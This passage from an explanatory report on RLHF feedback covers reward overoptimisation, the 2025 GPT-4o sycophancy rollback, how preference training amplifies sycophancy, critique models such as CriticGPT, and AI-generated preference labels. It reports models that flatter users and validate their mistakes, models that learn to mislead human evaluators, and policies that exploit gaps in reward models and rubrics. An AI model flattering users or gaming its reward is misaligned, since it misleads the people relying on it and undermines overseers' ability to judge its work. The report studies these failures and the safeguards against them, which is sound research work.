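The main weakness of these experiments is that the "true" reward came from a model. It always gave the same verdict on a pair, whereas human annotators often disagree. The proxies also had the same GPT-3 architecture as the gold model, and Gao and colleagues warned that correlations between reward models might stop the results applying to real annotators. If the proxies shared some of the gold model's blind spots, the experiments would underestimate overoptimisation. The shape of the curves is therefore more informative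 than the exact distance at which quality peaks.

The experiments also leave out the judgement gap, as the researchers acknowledged. The gold model's scores were correct by definition, so they contained no errors for a policy to exploit.

### When approval rises and quality does not

A judgement gap is harder to detect because people's approval can keep rising. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF can make evaluators approve of a model's answers more often without making the answers correct more often.

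The best-known public case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company described what had happened in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

#### The feedback signals

According to the longer post, OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data.

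Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In the shorter post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above a reply that agrees with the user's mistake, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing reply 1.5 points higher. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the correction's combined score is 0.25 higher. If the main signal's share falls to 55%, the agreeing reply's score is 0.125 higher. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy would divide the odds of the agreeing reply by about 150 at the first weighting and multiply them by about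 12 at the second.

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real weights. It called its explanation an early assessment. It reported no test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed. OpenAI also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

#### Why OpenAI released the update

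Results from the offline tests, which used fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no release test that specifically tracked it.

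OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and its testers' unease. It went with the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so a model that pleased users by agreeing with them would tend to do well. Thumbs ratings were also part of the new training signal, so the test was not independent of the training. Only the testers judged the model on more than whether users approved of it.

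#### Withdrawal and changes to the review

OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that its behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy to the release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users try new models early and give direct feedback.

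Most of these changes affect the review rather than the training signal. The shorter post also includes a promise to weight feedback towards long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret advice they liked at the time, but not when they never discover it was wrong.

### When training amplifies a bias in the labels

The GPT-4o case does not show how strong a bias has to be before training makes it worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out a condition for the ideal policy described earlier, which multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/β). When a user states a false belief, some of the model's possible replies agree and others correct it. For such a prompt, their result is equivalent to:

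new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of e^(r/β) over agreeing replies) / (average of e^(r/β) over correcting replies)

Training increases sycophancy only if the ratio of the two averages is greater than 1. Suppose the starting model agrees with the mistake 20% of the time and every agreeing reply scores 0.1 higher than every correction. If β is 0.05, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 7.4, and the trained model agrees 65% of the time. If the starting model never agrees with the mistake, the odds stay at zero whatever the ratio is.

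When optimisation is weak, the kind of reply with the higher average reward becomes more common. Strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring replies, so it can make the other kind more common instead. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and one in ten scores 2. Corrections have the higher average reward, and with β at 1, training reduces agreement from 20% to 13%. With β at 0.25, training increases agreement to 58%, because the policy concentrates on the rare agreeing replies that score 2. A developer who tested only a lightly optimised model could conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

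#### From labels to rewards

Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward gap to annotators' choices. If those choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and data are unlimited, agreeing replies get a higher average reward than corrections exactly when the average log-odds of annotators choosing them over corrections are positive. Annotators can therefore mildly prefer agreement in most pairs without giving it the higher average reward, if nearly all of them reject it in a few others. For example, if 60% of annotators choose the agreeing reply in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

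The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, since that person is likely to share the mistaken belief. This effect would apply to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings. It also fits the previous section's finding that Chatbot Arena users favoured agreement with invalid personal and moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators did not.

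#### Testing the prediction

The team tested how common such reward gaps are by taking factual questions and adding a user's wrong belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

They then used best-of-N sampling with a different language model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, so an average over all the prompts may hide the increase.

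This is good evidence that a reward gap predicts the direction of change. It is weaker evidence about annotators, because the experiment used already trained reward models and did not examine the labels they were trained on. The theory also assumes a perfectly fitted reward model and an ideal policy.

#### Disagreement about the cause

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that sycophancy is built into any training based on judgements of which response is better, so no amount of preference data can remove it. More data with the same bias would not remove it, but the evidence does not support the claim for all comparisons. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured corrections on most prompts, and Community Alignment shows that some groups of annotators do not reward agreement with invalid claims.

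Other researchers question how well the usual tests measure the effect of training on sycophancy. Many tests count how often a model changes its answer after a user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count mixes how strongly the user's claim influences the model with how strongly the model favoured its answer beforehand. If the same claim lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.5 in two models, one that began at 2 still favours the correct answer, while one that began at 1 switches. The paper reports that post-training mainly changes how strongly models favour their initial answers, which may explain why studies disagree about whether post-training increases sycophancy.

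Training could also amplify biases other than agreement with users. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for biases caused by changes in raters' state. Its argument relies on a similar process, in which the reward model learns a bias from the labels and the policy then exaggerates it.

### Safeguards and their limits

#### KL penalties and early stopping

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had only the same effect as early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

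*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a moderate penalty strengthened the link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it, while a larger penalty weakened it. A penalty coefficient of 0.5 could make training collapse.

Neither method reliably prevents a policy from exploiting a judgement gap, because doing so may require only a small change to the policy. In the example above, going from 20% to 65% agreement takes only about half a nat on those prompts. The final 2020 summariser moved 14 nats, so a limit loose enough for useful training could easily allow this change.

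Early stopping also requires developers to know when quality has peaked. They cannot determine this from the reward model's score, so they need people to judge outputs from several points in training. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 65% win rate from a 60% one, they would need nearly 1,500 comparisons for each version of the model. If the people judging share the annotators' blind spots, quality will appear to peak later than it does.

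#### Fresh labels

Labels on the current policy's outputs can correct the reward model where it has started to fail. Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies against their earlier reward model and had annotators judge many of the resulting summaries. The training data for the final reward model included 1,404 comparisons between reference summaries and summaries from three of these policies. Those three had moved between 3.8 and 19 nats, and the final policies stayed within that range, at 14 and 18 nats.

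Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of repeating this process. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts an extra gold reward of b·d·log k. In the example with b = 0.5 and a peak at 7.4 nats, two stages would raise the gold reward from 1.36 to 2.30. The formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up, and it must fail if the stages become too short.

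Ackermann and colleagues propose a method that needs no new labels. It repeatedly retrains the reward model, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current outputs. This can help only if such comparisons exist, and the old data may contain nothing like the 250-nat policy's strange summaries.

Neither method corrects mistakes in judgement that annotators share. New labels may even reinforce these mistakes if the policy has become better at producing errors that annotators miss.

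#### Several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and lower the reward when the models disagree. If three models give an odd phrase scores of 5, 1 and 0, using the lowest score removes the incentive to write it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation.

Ensembles of reward models work best when the models make different mistakes. Models trained on the same comparisons may all score long summaries too highly, and using the lowest of their scores will not then remove the bias. If annotators consistently miss a false statement, accurate reward models will all predict that annotators will approve of the text containing it.

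#### A penalty for agreement

To reduce sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They derived the smallest change that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example where agreeing replies score 0.1 higher, the penalty is 0.1, and the trained policy agrees 20% of the time, the same as the starting model.

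They did not train a model with this penalty, though they cite a 2024 study in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The method needs a program that detects both false beliefs and agreement with them. Agreement can be implicit, as when a reply leaves out the evidence against the user's view. A policy trained against the penalty could learn to agree in ways the program doesn't detect.

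#### Judges who gave no training labels

Ouyang and colleagues asked people who had produced no training data to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3. This kind of test can show whether a policy has learned to please only its own annotators, but it can't detect errors of judgement that both groups would make. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment, the evaluators hadn't supplied the training labels either, but they were still more likely to approve wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF.

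To measure a judgement gap, researchers need a standard better than the annotators' ordinary judgement, such as verified answers or judgements from experts with enough time to check. Summaries and advice rarely come with verified answers, so researchers usually have to rely on slow, expensive human checking.

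## Can AI systems help annotators or take their place?

An annotator can check a short summary of a Reddit post in a few minutes, but has to read a whole novel before judging a summary of it. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), annotators took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarise it. In the time needed to produce 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons for short passages, they could have covered at most 2,000 books.

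### Summarising a book in parts

In that study, OpenAI divided the task so that annotators could supervise the model without reading whole books. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, roughly 200 of them for an average book, and a model summarises each one in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, and the model summarises the result. This continues until one summary covers the whole book, usually after three rounds of merging. The model's 2,048-token input also includes as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit, to help it follow the story.

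Annotators supervised the model one step at a time. They either wrote a summary, of a passage or of a set of joined summaries, or chose the better of two summaries the model had written. Comparing three summaries of the same passage took about 1.8 minutes per comparison, including reading time, while writing a summary took 6.5 minutes.

The team also used these data to test whether imitating better demonstrations would work as well as training on comparisons, a question the 2020 study had left open. On single passages, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons were therefore the better use of annotators' time once the model had seen enough examples to write reasonable summaries.

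Annotators still had to read the books to evaluate whole summaries. The researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the models could not have seen in training. Two annotators read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model-written summary was better. The best 175-billion-parameter model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were far worse than the human ones.

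Ratings for whole books were also lower than for any of the smaller tasks, because errors accumulated. If each step preserves a given fact 95% of the time, the fact is still correct after the first summary and three rounds of merging only 81% of the time. Annotators checking any single step would see 95% accuracy.

Annotators could not catch these inherited errors because their instructions were to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". At the next level, an annotator following the instructions would have to accept the proposal as fact. Wu and colleagues thought letting annotators consult the original text might have helped, but this would have made the task harder and required models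 that could read more at once.

Dividing the book into passages also caused faults. A clue in a mystery may look too minor to include in a summary, so it is lost before the ending explains it. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Training on only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and their combined summary gave results about as good as training on every level. One possible reason is that annotators agreed less often when they had to work from incoherent summaries.

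The method makes a finished summary easier to check, because a reader who doubts a statement can often trace it through the levels to the original passage. Today's models can process far more text at once, but annotators still need hours to read a novel.

### Critiques that point to faults

An AI system can also help by showing an annotator where to look. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to write critiques of summaries. In one example, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom but omits that the kingdom is in a video game, Minecraft, and the critique points this out. An annotator can confirm the omission by finding the word "Minecraft" in the story, which is much easier than noticing it unaided.

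The researchers gave annotators summaries of particular aspects of a passage and asked them to list every fault they could find. Some annotators also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt or edit. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, deliberately putting a hard-to-spot flaw in some of theirs. The person who wrote each misleading summary later checked whether annotators had found the planted flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

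| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which annotators found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms of misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The planted flaws are the strongest evidence that help lets annotators find real faults, because a rise in reported faults alone could come from annotators accepting every plausible complaint. Even with help, annotators missed more than half of the planted flaws. Invalid criticisms also rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary, because annotators made more criticisms and about the same share were valid. Annotators edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, so many of the "human" criticisms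 were in the model's words.

The experiment measured fault-finding, whereas reward models are trained on choices between two summaries. Saunders and colleagues first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with. They also found that models could sometimes recognise a poor summary but not explain what was wrong with it, and larger models did not clearly close this gap.

### CriticGPT and false alarms

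OpenAI later applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to find mistakes in ChatGPT's answers. Annotators inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had caught them, which is much harder with ordinary code. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and then used it to train CriticGPT, as in ordinary RLHF.

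The human reviewers came from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs. Annotators also preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the tasks. They did not claim that CriticGPT could beat the best human reviewers.

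CriticGPT also reported many more trivial or imaginary bugs than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false alarms. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + c × number of passages criticised

A higher c favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

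False alarms matter most when serious faults are rare. If 10 answers in 100 have a serious fault, and a critic flags 80% of these but also 30% of the good answers, it flags 8 faulty answers and 27 good ones. Only 23% of its warnings are right, and an annotator who trusts them all will mark down the good answers too.

When annotators started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments, they produced fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than those of unaided annotators, but no more than CriticGPT's own reviews, so people contributed mainly by rejecting bad criticisms.

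CriticGPT was also useful for checking old training data, most of which did not involve code. The researchers ran it on answers that one annotator had rated "flawless" and asked people to review those in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got similarly low ratings. The comparison exaggerates how much critiques improve people's judgement, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, but it does show that such a model can direct annotators to labels worth rechecking.

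The researchers did not test whether training a coding model on assisted judgements improved its code. They warned that critics might remove some human biases but add consistent new ones, which could make training worse.

### Training from written feedback

A model can also be trained directly on a person's written criticism. For the young man's summary of his beach date, an annotator might write: "Say that he has never been on a date before. The three years refer to an earlier girlfriend."

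Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used written comments on summaries to train GPT-3. A language model rewrote each summary several times in response to a comment, and a program chose the rewrite whose meaning was closest to the comment. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the chosen rewrites. They used only 100 comments, which they wrote themselves. People preferred the resulting summaries to the ones Reddit posters had written 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points.

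*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) repeated the team's earlier work on a larger scale. Hired annotators wrote 5,000 comments, each about the most important fault in a summary, and also wrote their own summaries. People preferred these to the Reddit posters' summaries 72% of the time, so they were a tougher standard. This time, a language model chose the rewrite that best followed the comment.

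| Method, with up to 5,000 examples | Preferred to annotators' summaries |
|---|---|
| The original instruction-following model | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on that model's summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on rewrites based on comments | 31.3% |
| The same, then best of 64 chosen by a reward model trained on comparisons | 50.8% |

The tougher standard explains why these win rates are lower than in 2022, but not why the method, with 100 comments, now did worse than the original model when in 2022 it had done better. Scheurer and colleagues thought the reason might be that their own comments had often described what a better summary should include, while the hired annotators' comments were more varied.

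The comparisons were at least as useful as the comments. Using the reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries from the original model beat every method that relied on fine-tuning alone, though it took far more computation per summary. Using both kinds of feedback gave the best result.

In a further test, people preferred the model's rewritten summaries 59.4% of the time when it rewrote them without a comment and 63.9% of the time when it had one. Choosing the best of five such rewrites raised this to 69.1%. Much of the improvement therefore came from asking the model to try again. Even the chosen rewrites addressed the comment's main point only 57% of the time. These results come from GPT-3-era models, and current models may follow comments much more reliably.

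### Preference labels from a language model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) can replace annotators' comparisons entirely with a model's. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the Reddit summaries from the 2020 study. The judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large language model, read instructions, a post and two summaries, and wrote an explanation of which summary was better. The researchers then measured the probability it gave to answering "1" or "2". They did this twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, and averaged the results, because language models can favour an answer for its position.

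The resulting label is a probability, such as 60% for summary B. A reward model trained on it learns a reward gap between the summaries of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. But the 60% measures the judge's uncertainty, which may differ from the share of people who would choose B.

The team trained one policy on the AI judge's labels and another on the 2020 annotators' labels. Human evaluators preferred the AI-labelled policy to an imitation-trained model 71% of the time, and the human-labelled policy 73% of the time. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, each won half the time. Results for helpful conversation were similarly close. On a harmlessness test, evaluators considered 88% of replies from the AI-labelled policy harmless, compared with 76% from the human-labelled policy.

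These are good results for the AI judge, since the 2020 annotators were closely supervised. Lee and colleagues also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two did not improve on human labels alone, though the researchers thought other ways of combining them might.

The judge did not need to be especially accurate. PaLM 2 Large matched annotators' choices 78% of the time, while the smallest version of PaLM 2 matched only 62.7%. Evaluators still preferred a policy trained on the smallest model's labels to the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. This fits the earlier calculation, in which random label errors usually leave the better output ahead.

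The two policies' summaries differed in ways that the win rates did not show. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as a writer's age of 20, where the AI-trained policy did not. The AI-trained policy sometimes wrote less fluently, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post had asked no such question. One of the 2020 reward models, trained on human choices, similarly favoured added requests for advice. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but it was too small to rule one out.

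### How to tell whether a judge is right

Researchers usually validate a language-model judge by comparing how often it agrees with annotators to how often people agree with each other. Lee and colleagues compared their judge's 78% agreement with a human rate of 73% to 77%, but they measured the 78% only on comparisons where the annotator had been highly confident. Those are easier than average, so the judge would probably have scored lower on the comparisons behind the human figure.

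A fairer comparison would still not show that a judge is right. Suppose that in 80 of 100 comparisons, 80% of annotators choose the better summary. In the other 20, 80% choose the worse summary, which contains a convincing false statement. Two annotators would then agree 68% of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with an annotator | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 68% | 68% |
| Always makes the majority's choice | 80% | 80% |
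| Always chooses the better summary | 68% | 100% |

Validating judges by their agreement with human annotators would rank a judge that accepts every convincing falsehood above one that is always right. It would also make the judge that is always right look no better than an ordinary annotator.

Some biases are easy to detect without knowing the right answers. If a judge changes its choice when the two summaries swap places, at least one of its answers depended on position. Lee and colleagues found this position bias more often in their smaller judges. They averaged the results from both orders, which largely corrects for it.

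Biases that AI judges share with people are harder to find because they raise agreement between the two. A preference for length may be one such bias. When Scheurer and colleagues tested ways of choosing among rewritten summaries, human evaluators preferred the longest summary to a random choice 65% of the time, but preferred the language-model judge's pick to a random choice only 56% of the time. Longer rewrites may have covered more of the post, but this kind of test cannot separate useful detail from padding.

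Validation therefore needs some examples with independently known answers. One way to get them is to plant errors, as both critique studies did. A researcher could add a false statement to an otherwise good summary, polish the summary's wording, and see whether the judge still prefers the plainer, accurate version. Researchers should report results for such pairs separately, since an average over mostly easy comparisons can hide a judge's failure on the ones that matter.

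### Rewards from written criteria

Rubrics like those in the newer instruction-following tests can also supply rewards for training. A language model checks each output against the criteria, and the reward is typically the weighted share of criteria that the output meets. The table applies an invented rubric to three summaries of the beach post.

| Criterion | Points | His own summary | Summary A | Summary B |
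|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that this is his first ever date | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Says that they are going to the beach | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks for advice about the date | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Contains nothing false or misleading | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

A rubric applies to every summary the policy writes for that post, while a comparison covers only two outputs. It also makes the standard visible, so someone who thinks the day the poster met the girl matters more than his lack of experience can see why summary A lost and argue for different points. Checking whether a summary mentions a first date is also easier for the judge than weighing every quality at once.

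The judge can give a probability for each criterion instead of a yes or no. If it gives "yes" a 75% chance on a criterion worth 4 points, the summary earns 3 points. Lee and colleagues tested a related but simpler method without separate criteria. During reinforcement learning, a model gave a probability to each possible score from 1 to 10 for every output, and the reward was the average score weighted by these probabilities. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those of a policy trained through a separate reward model. The same small model was the judge in both cases. One likely advantage is that this method did not depend on a reward model trained only on the policy's early outputs.

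A rubric can still reward bad outputs. The one above has no criterion for brevity, so a summary that repeats the request for advice five times would also get full marks. Training a policy hard against a rubric encourages it to exploit such gaps, and adding criteria closes only the gaps someone has thought of. The judge can also be wrong about whether a summary meets a criterion. "Asks for advice" is simple to check, but "contains nothing false or misleading" requires the same careful reading that annotators often fail to do.

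### When annotators use chatbots

Labels bought from people may already come from a language model. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that when workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace summarised 16 abstracts of medical research papers, they used language models for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The researchers trained a classifier on summaries known to be written by people and others generated by a language model, then applied it to the workers' submissions. They combined this with keystroke records, which can help show whether someone typed a summary or pasted it in. Anthropic recruited most of the annotators for its 2022 dataset through Mechanical Turk.

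The figure comes from one small task on one website in 2023, and classifiers of this kind make mistakes. Summarising an abstract is also especially easy to hand to a chatbot. The researchers warned that other writing tasks whose instructions fit easily into a prompt were likely to be affected similarly. These would include demonstrations, written critiques and reasons for a choice. Even for comparisons, which involve no writing, an annotator can paste two summaries into a chatbot and copy its answer.

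Labels that annotators secretly take from a chatbot can make a dataset look more reliable than it is. Suppose annotators agree with each other 72% of the time, and a chatbot agrees with each of them equally often. If 40% of labels come from that chatbot, two labels for the same comparison both come from it 16% of the time, and those pairs always match. The measured agreement rate then rises to about 76%.

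The effect on validation is worse, because a developer who tests the same chatbot as a judge against these labels will find 83% agreement instead of 72%. The agreement is higher because the chatbot is partly being compared with itself. Rules against using language models, like those for NVIDIA's 2025 annotators, reduce this risk only if people follow them. Checks against planted errors still work, as long as nobody treats the chatbot's mistakes as the correct answers.

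### Which judgements developers still buy

Developers now use both human and AI judgements. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes AI feedback as a way to complement or replace human feedback, especially where human labels are scarce, expensive or inconsistent.

Developers seem to have moved towards buying human work that needs expertise, such as the specialists' comparisons in NVIDIA's 2025 data and the expert-written rubrics of *AdvancedIF*. Outsiders cannot tell how much each kind of work improves the developers' models.

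The case for replacing people is strongest for routine comparisons. On Reddit summaries, AI labels produced a policy that evaluators liked as much as one trained on human labels, at a fraction of the cost. Human labels also have flaws, since annotators get tired, miss errors and sometimes ask a chatbot. With a cheaper AI judge, a developer on a fixed budget can also label far more outputs, including the policy's latest ones, which helps keep the reward model up to date.

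One argument for keeping human annotators is that the preferences being modelled are human. A language model can predict whether users in Sabah will accept an answer about Malaysian independence, but researchers can only check the prediction by asking those users. People may also catch errors that an AI judge misses, because their mistakes can differ from the model's. If a policy and its judge come from the same model, both may lack the same fact, and more labels from that judge won't reveal the gap. Lee and colleagues warned that AI labels could pass on a judge's biases and that training could amplify them. They thought carefully trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment.

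Keeping people for this purpose may require only hundreds of comparisons, rather than millions. If a judge is right about 80% of the time, roughly 700 comparisons with verified answers are enough to estimate its accuracy to within 3 percentage points. Each verified answer may cost far more than an ordinary label, because it has to come from someone with the time and knowledge to check it. Checking a summary of a new novel, for example, could take someone 12 hours of reading.
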